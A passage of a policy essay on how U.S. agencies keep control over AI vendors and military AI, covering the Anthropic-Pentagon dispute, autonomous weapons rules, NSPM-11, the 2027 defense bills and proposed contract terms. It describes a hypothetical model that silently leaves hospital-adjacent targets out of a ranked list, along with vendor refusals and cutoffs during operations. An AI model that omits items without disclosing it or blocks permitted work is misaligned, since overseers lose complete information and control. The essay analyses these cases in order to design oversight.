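| Changes a model in service | Yes, if results change without an official's approval | Central to the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
| Cuts off access during operations | Yes | The Pentagon alleged this at first, then stopped relying on it |

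A contractual limit is easiest to accept when its meaning is clear. Suppose an agency wants to search the phone locations of two million Americans for 40 suspects. If the contract bans "mass surveillance" without defining it, someone must decide whether the ban covers this search. If the vendor decides, it is choosing how the government investigates, even if it only meant to protect the public. The contract should define the term, perhaps by the number of people searched or the need for a warrant, so that officials can apply it without asking the company.

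Michael made the more serious allegation that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. This would have given a company the final word on a particular operation, a decision the rule reserves for officials. Anthropic may have meant it as a concession, since the alternative was no exceptions. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Even so, a vendor that wants to respect officials' authority should not offer to judge exceptions. The contract could instead let a named official grant them and require a written record.

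### Refusals, updates and sudden cutoffs

Most refusals are visible. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff. They could see that they had received no answer, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A partial refusal is worse because it may go unnoticed. Suppose an officer asks a model to rank 200 possible targets, and its safety training leads it to leave out 12 near hospitals. The officer sees 188 and assumes the list is complete. The omission may well be humane, but it means the vendor has decided which sites the commander considers. The commander should see all 200, with the hospitals marked.

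An agency can guard against this by requiring a model to report every item it leaves out, and by testing it on lists whose contents officials already know. Removing all safeguards is a cruder solution. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* suggests that some built-in limits could back up the military's own oversight. That seems right for limits officials have studied and accepted.

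Updates are harder to supervise because a new version can change thousands of results at once. On the evidence in the California case, the Pentagon had fairly good control over updates to Claude. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version as a separate model before approving it. The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly build a flaw into the next version. Testing might miss such a flaw, but that is true of every vendor's models. Hegseth also aims to field new models within 30 days of release, which would leave less time to look for one.

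OpenAI's published description of its deal suggests that it gave up more in the contract than Anthropic would, but may have kept more technical control. If OpenAI can update its filters on its own, a request that worked on Monday could fail on Tuesday without any official approving the change. The Pentagon could reasonably accept this from a company it trusts, but testing each change first, as with any other update, would be safer.

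A vendor takes a decision away from officials most directly when it cuts off a system during an operation. If it disconnected a system that officers were using to track incoming missiles, it would change the course of the battle, whatever its reasons. A vendor that objects to how an agency uses its product should be able to end the contract, but only after a notice period long enough for the agency to switch. The government recognized that switching takes time when it called Anthropic a security risk but ordered the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

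### Dependence on one supplier

A vendor's refusal does the most damage when the agency has no alternative. Agencies are supposed to be able to continue a critical function without the contractor, but in early 2026 the Pentagon could not have done this for work that relied on Claude. Michael later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The Washington Post, in a report Tillipman cites, said commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it during the Iran campaign.

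Replacing Claude then took longer than the Pentagon had ordered. More than six months after Hegseth's announcement, a tenth of the classified work still had to move. Trade associations told the California court that companies had lost contracts and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. Goodwin and Salem explain that removing Claude completely was so difficult because Microsoft and Amazon include it in products that agencies use widely, and because programmers have used it to write software that nobody can later identify as its work.

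But the Pentagon moved most of its classified work in about half a year, during a war, which is fast for a military computer system. The episode shows a serious but temporary loss of control, not that the Pentagon could never have managed without Anthropic. The Pentagon now has several models available, which makes another such crisis less likely. Models with public weights, such as Nemotron, give extra protection because an agency can keep a copy on its own computers that the maker cannot withdraw or change.

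Using several models creates a smaller problem, because two models may rank the same 200 buildings differently. Sankar said that users who build applications choose which model to use, so an officer who switches to a faster one may also change which buildings a commander sees first. For sensitive tasks, a commander should compare the models' results before approving the choice.

The Pentagon still depends on Palantir. Toh and Mullins point out that the company owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. The Pentagon can now exchange the models inside the platform, but the platform itself would be much harder to replace, since it also holds the data and the tools officers use every day. Toh and Mullins propose that the government rebuild its own ability to run key parts of its AI systems, starting with the data. This would cost more at first, and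 the Pentagon is short of people to do it. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, retirements, buyouts and job cuts have depleted the staff who manage its purchases.

An agency can test how much it depends on its main AI vendor before a dispute arises. It could switch off the vendor's model for a day during an exercise and have staff do the same work with a second model or by hand. If staff can still find and check targets, though more slowly, the agency has kept control of the function. If the work stops, the vendor has power over the agency's decisions, even if it never uses that power.

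## Limits in force and limits proposed

No publicly known federal statute forbids the military from letting a machine choose and attack a target. The limits on AI in security work are mostly executive policies, which a president or a department can change without Congress. One of the strictest, a 2024 list of prohibited uses, lasted less than 20 months. For now, an official who wants a firm limit on a particular system may have to write it into the contract.

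| Rule and status | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who can waive it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: in force, with an update due since September 2026 | The Defense Department | Fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review, with some exceptions | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Reports and waiver notices to Congress |
| Nuclear policy statements: no public withdrawal known | The executive branch, as a matter of policy | Removing people from the decision to use nuclear weapons | The President can change the policy | Mainly through secret briefings to Congress |
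| OMB memorandum M-25-21: in force | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Using high-impact AI without testing and human oversight | An agency's chief AI officer | Public inventories and reports to OMB |
| 2024 national security framework: almost certainly rescinded | Agencies using AI in national security systems | A list of named uses | Nobody, for the listed uses | Internal agency oversight |
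| NSPM-11: in force since June 2026 | National security agencies | Relying on AI that a vendor can disable or change without approval | Agency heads, for some vendor contracts only | Reports to the White House |

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that select their own targets is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the military but not the CIA, and it affects vendors only through what the Pentagon agrees to buy. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each attack. A person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

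The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Its main safeguard is a review by senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from this review, as are supervised defenses against incoming attacks on ships and bases. When the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, but not the requirement for a legal opinion. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks.

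Outsiders can learn little about how the reviews work. In 2023 the Pentagon stayed quiet when reporters asked how it was carrying them out, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The Pentagon must also notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy). It does not have to send another notice if a waiver expected to last six months lasts three years. Basumallik and colleagues sensibly propose requiring one.

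President Trump's June 5, 2026, memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. The deadline was September 3, but no new version is publicly known. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could radically change American policy. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of any change, so the defense committees may know more than the public.

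Pentagon leaders worry that an enemy with fewer rules will act faster. Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This worry is reasonable when buying weapons, since a slow review could keep a useful weapon from troops for months. It is much weaker as an argument about combat, because the review ends before the weapon reaches the battlefield and a commander can authorize its use in advance for a limited area and time. If reviews take too long, the Pentagon can assign more people to them.

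### Nuclear weapons

The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Both are statements of policy that set no penalty, and a new administration can replace the posture review.

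The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a stronger proposal in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The proposal would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also ban using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out of its draft.

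The committee's ban seems narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. Suppose a model combines radar and satellite data and outputs a 97% chance that missiles are approaching. The President would still decide whether to launch, but might have only ten minutes and no other assessment to rely on. In November 1979, a training scenario loaded by mistake made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A law that protects the President's decision should also require a check like this that does not depend on the model.

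The argument about speed is weakest here. Short warning times are a reason to improve sensors and communications, but the United States does not need a machine to order retaliation, because its missile submarines at sea could still respond after a surprise attack.

### High-impact AI under M-25-21

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025), covers much of the screening and ranking that civilian agencies do. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that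 doesn't meet these requirements.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, which is fairly open for a waiver process. But an agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that its system is not high-impact, as the Department of Homeland Security did with ELITE. Anyone who disagrees with that decision has to argue from a short public inventory entry.

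OMB could fix this by counting a ranking as a principal basis whenever the ranking determines which cases officials never examine. An agency could then no longer rely on the argument that officials check each result.

The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, so it leaves out most military targeting and much intelligence work. NSPM-11 called for a separate policy on those systems by September 3, consistent with M-25-21 to the extent appropriate. No public version of that policy is known.

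### The 2024 framework and its replacement

National security systems used to have their own list of prohibited uses. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 came with a *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* in October 2024. Among other things, the framework barred agencies from using AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
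- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people;
- make the final determination of someone's immigration status or entry into the country;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without an adequate warning to the reader;
- remove people from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

Under the framework, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist was also a high-impact use that required extra safeguards. Agencies could waive those safeguards, but the framework provided no waiver for the prohibited uses.

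The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance issued under that memorandum, so it is almost certainly no longer in force, although the rescinding sentence does not name it. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) also describes the new memorandum as replacing the old one.

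Some of the prohibited uses remain unlawful under other laws. The First Amendment still protects speech, and immigration statutes assign visa decisions to consular officers. The requirements for casualty estimates and for warnings on intelligence reports were more specific, and their loss matters more. The law of war still requires precautions, but it does not specify how thoroughly to test a model that counts the people in a building.

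NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, requires testing, and keeps commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the civil liberties language as lip service. That may be too harsh, because a classified annex and several later policies could contain firmer limits. But the published text is much more specific about vendors. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can allow exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two presidential assistants.

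These rules protect officials from a vendor that wants to control an operation. They do little about officials who let a model decide.

### Agreements with other governments

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

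There is therefore no text for an American commander to follow or for China to violate. "Involved" could mean approving every strike or switching on a system once a month. The November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi was narrower but clearer. According to the White House's written account, both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding created a legal duty or a way to inspect the other side's systems, so each side would probably learn of a breach only through intelligence or an accident.

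No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed one in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of negotiators worked on a draft that calls for context-appropriate human judgment and control, and were to report to a review conference in 2026. But the group works by consensus, so a few states can block a result. In November 2025, more than 150 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution urging the group to finish its work, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

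Without a treaty, an American limit would not bind anyone else, which gives some support to the worry about faster enemies. But many of the limits also help the side that adopts them. An army that checks whether its target data is out of date wastes fewer missiles and is less likely to hit its own troops.

### The 2027 defense bills

The House and Senate armed services committees tried to write rules for military AI into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress passes this act almost every year, so it is the most likely way for these limits to become law.

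The Senate committee's draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could reveal a fault before it kills anyone. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's independent testing office would check that systems work under realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

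The draft would also ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment and ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate human judgment", the phrase on which the first ban depends. The Arms Control Association found the surveillance provisions less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

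The House committee's version would do more about software like Maven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explains that the Pentagon would need rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The rules would cover planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The Pentagon would also have to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. It would have a year to write the policy.

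Combining the two versions would be better than choosing either one, because the House text covers the software that shapes a commander's choices and the Senate text would create records of how the software shaped them.

Which systems these limits cover depends on how they define an autonomous weapon. The 2023 directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets on their own, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's bill, in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the "or", the bill would cover a weapon that only identified targets, even if a person fired it. A targeting platform might still fall outside the bill because it is not a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need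 an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead, because people often confuse them.

The committee's draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would make it policy to "maximize uses" of AI with continuous and rigorous human oversight. The draft also borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

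Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but expects Congress to have trouble loosening restrictions as AI improves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit them. Expiry dates would suit technical requirements, but they would be a mistake for the nuclear ban, because better AI does not weaken the case for the ban.

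None of these provisions is known to have become law. The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier. Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war in Iran, so the votes are weak evidence of how much support AI limits have. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include them (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

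### Extending the reserved-work rule

The rule on inherently governmental functions has a gap for software licenses and other transaction agreements. Congress could close it by basing the requirement for a written determination on how an agency uses AI instead of how the agency obtains it. An agency would have to prepare a determination before any AI helped to select targets, nominate people for watchlists or rank them for investigation. It would also need one for a new use of a model it already had.

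OMB could do part of this by revising the 2011 policy letter. Extending it to other transaction agreements would probably require Congress to act, because the procurement office's authority concerns procurement contracts. The agency would write the determination, and most AI purchases would not need one, though technology companies might still complain of more paperwork.

### Bans, waivers and certificates

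Goodwin and Salem propose that Congress bar contractors from supplying AI that has autonomous weapons or mass surveillance capabilities, or require the Defense Department to certify that it does not use purchased AI for those purposes. They cite Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, which restricts federal purchases from certain Chinese companies. Agencies carried out that section through procurement rules.

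A ban on capabilities would be hard to apply and might exclude nearly every modern model, because the same general-purpose model can summarize shipping records or profile a million people. Section 889 is a limited precedent, since an inspector can identify a camera by its brand, but a software license doesn't show what an analyst will ask the model. Congress should instead ban the use, require logs that would reveal it, and apply the ban to the agency as well as its contractors.

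If a department can waive such a ban whenever national security requires, it may do so for the very operations the ban was meant to stop. But a ban with no exceptions may also fail, because a president facing an emergency would have a strong reason to ignore or repeal it. The 2024 framework allowed no waivers for its prohibited uses, and it did not last.

The ban on contractor interrogations, which allows waivers of up to 60 days, is a better template. A similar limit for AI should also cap renewals, because six consecutive 60-day waivers would last almost a year. One senior official should sign each waiver, and Congress should receive the reason within days. The official should also have to publish the number of waivers, even when the details are secret. No waiver should allow a model to launch a nuclear weapon.

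Certification has a different weakness: officials may sign whatever staff put in front of them. A certificate would mean more if it came from the official who runs the operation and included recent results on how many planted errors reviewers caught. It should name the model version and expire when that version changes. An independent tester could then repeat the planted-error test without warning. These requirements would not prove that the official had exercised judgment, but they would make a false or careless signature much easier to expose.

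### Building government capacity

All these proposals need officials who understand the technology. NSPM-11 tells agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities, and plans a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The reserve could be useful in a crisis, but many of the best candidates will work for AI vendors or own shares in them, so an agency should not let them judge those vendors' products.

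Goodwin and Salem's long-term plan for government-built tools would be very expensive if it meant training a leading model from scratch, and the result might be worse than a commercial model. Agencies could instead start with publicly available models and hire enough people to adapt and test them. The ability to test matters most, because agencies need it whether they build or buy a model.

Congress has started to require tests of military AI. Under the 2026 defense authorization act, the Pentagon must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven easily meets that threshold, but a model used by 60 people in a targeting cell would not, even though its errors could be just as deadly.

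### Terms for an AI contract

An agency can improve its own contracts without waiting for Congress. Appendix C of the 2011 policy letter is a checklist for managing contractors whose work comes close to reserved functions. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011) wrote it for human contractors, but its main duties adapt well to AI. The table applies them to a hypothetical system that finds vehicles and buildings in drone video and drafts target nominations. The first five terms come from Appendix C, and the last four are additions for AI.

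| Term | What the contract could require | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | The system may label vehicles and buildings but not people; a named officer sets the alert threshold between 80 and 90 | A setting outside the signed range |
| Final approval | A nomination has no effect until an officer has examined the original images and signed it | Approvals with no record that anyone opened the images |
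| Qualified staff | The system delivers no more than 24 nominations per trained reviewer per shift | Daily counts of nominations and reviewers |
| Labels | Each output shows the model version, its confidence and the date of the newest image | Finished reports that contain unlabeled output |
| Conflicts of interest | The vendor discloses any stake in the results and does not grade its own product | Undisclosed interests, or results that an independent test contradicts |
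| Logs | The agency keeps records of inputs, outputs, settings and reviews where neither the vendor nor the model can edit them | Missing or altered entries |
| Audit rights | A tester chosen by the agency can examine the vendor and its suppliers, including the model's maker | Late or refused requests |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice, and the agency tries each new version on past cases before approving it | A version number that the agency has not approved |
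| Exit | The vendor returns data in a usable form and keeps the service running for nine months after either side ends the contract | A failed exercise in switching systems |

The staffing term will probably cause the most arguments. It assumes a proper check takes 20 minutes, so one reviewer can do 24 in an eight-hour shift and ten can do 240. If two of them transfer to another unit, the limit falls to 192. A commander in the middle of an offensive will want to raise the limit. The contract could allow this for 48 hours if the commander gives a written reason, which would leave a record that approvals from that period deserved less trust.

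Payment terms also affect whether approval becomes a formality. A vendor that earned a fee for each approved nomination would profit from a screen that made approval quick and rejection tedious. The agency should pay a flat fee or reward accuracy in independent tests. It should also control the design of the approval screen.

Labels have to stay with a model's text when people copy it. If an analyst pastes a model's paragraph into a briefing without its label, a general may mistake the paragraph for the analyst's own judgment. The system could attach a short marker to exported text, and the agency could make staff responsible for keeping it. This would restore some of what the 2024 framework required for intelligence reports.

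Requiring vendors to give notice of changes conflicts with the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release. If the notice period began only at release, the agency would have to finish its trial within those 30 days for the Pentagon to meet its target. The vendor could give notice before release and let the agency start its trial early. An urgent security repair may not be able to wait for a trial, so the contract could allow the vendor to install it immediately with the agency's consent, provided that officers treated the system's results as unconfirmed until the trial was complete.

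Nine months of continued service is cautious, since the Pentagon took somewhat less time to move most of its classified work off Claude. An agency that had already practiced switching to another model could manage with a shorter period.

Vendors may resist audits to protect trade secrets. The agency can address this concern by using a tester who signs a confidentiality agreement and does not work for a competitor. It will have more trouble with a company that sells everyone the same subscription and refuses special terms. Officials have more freedom to negotiate under other transaction agreements, so a prototype is a good opportunity to settle audit terms before the agency depends on the product.

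When an agency builds its own model instead of using a vendor's, its head can set most of the same terms in an internal order. The order should name the officer who sets the threshold, limit the daily number of nominations and require a trial before each update. Someone outside the development team should keep the logs, because the agency's engineers may also be reluctant to report that their system does not work.
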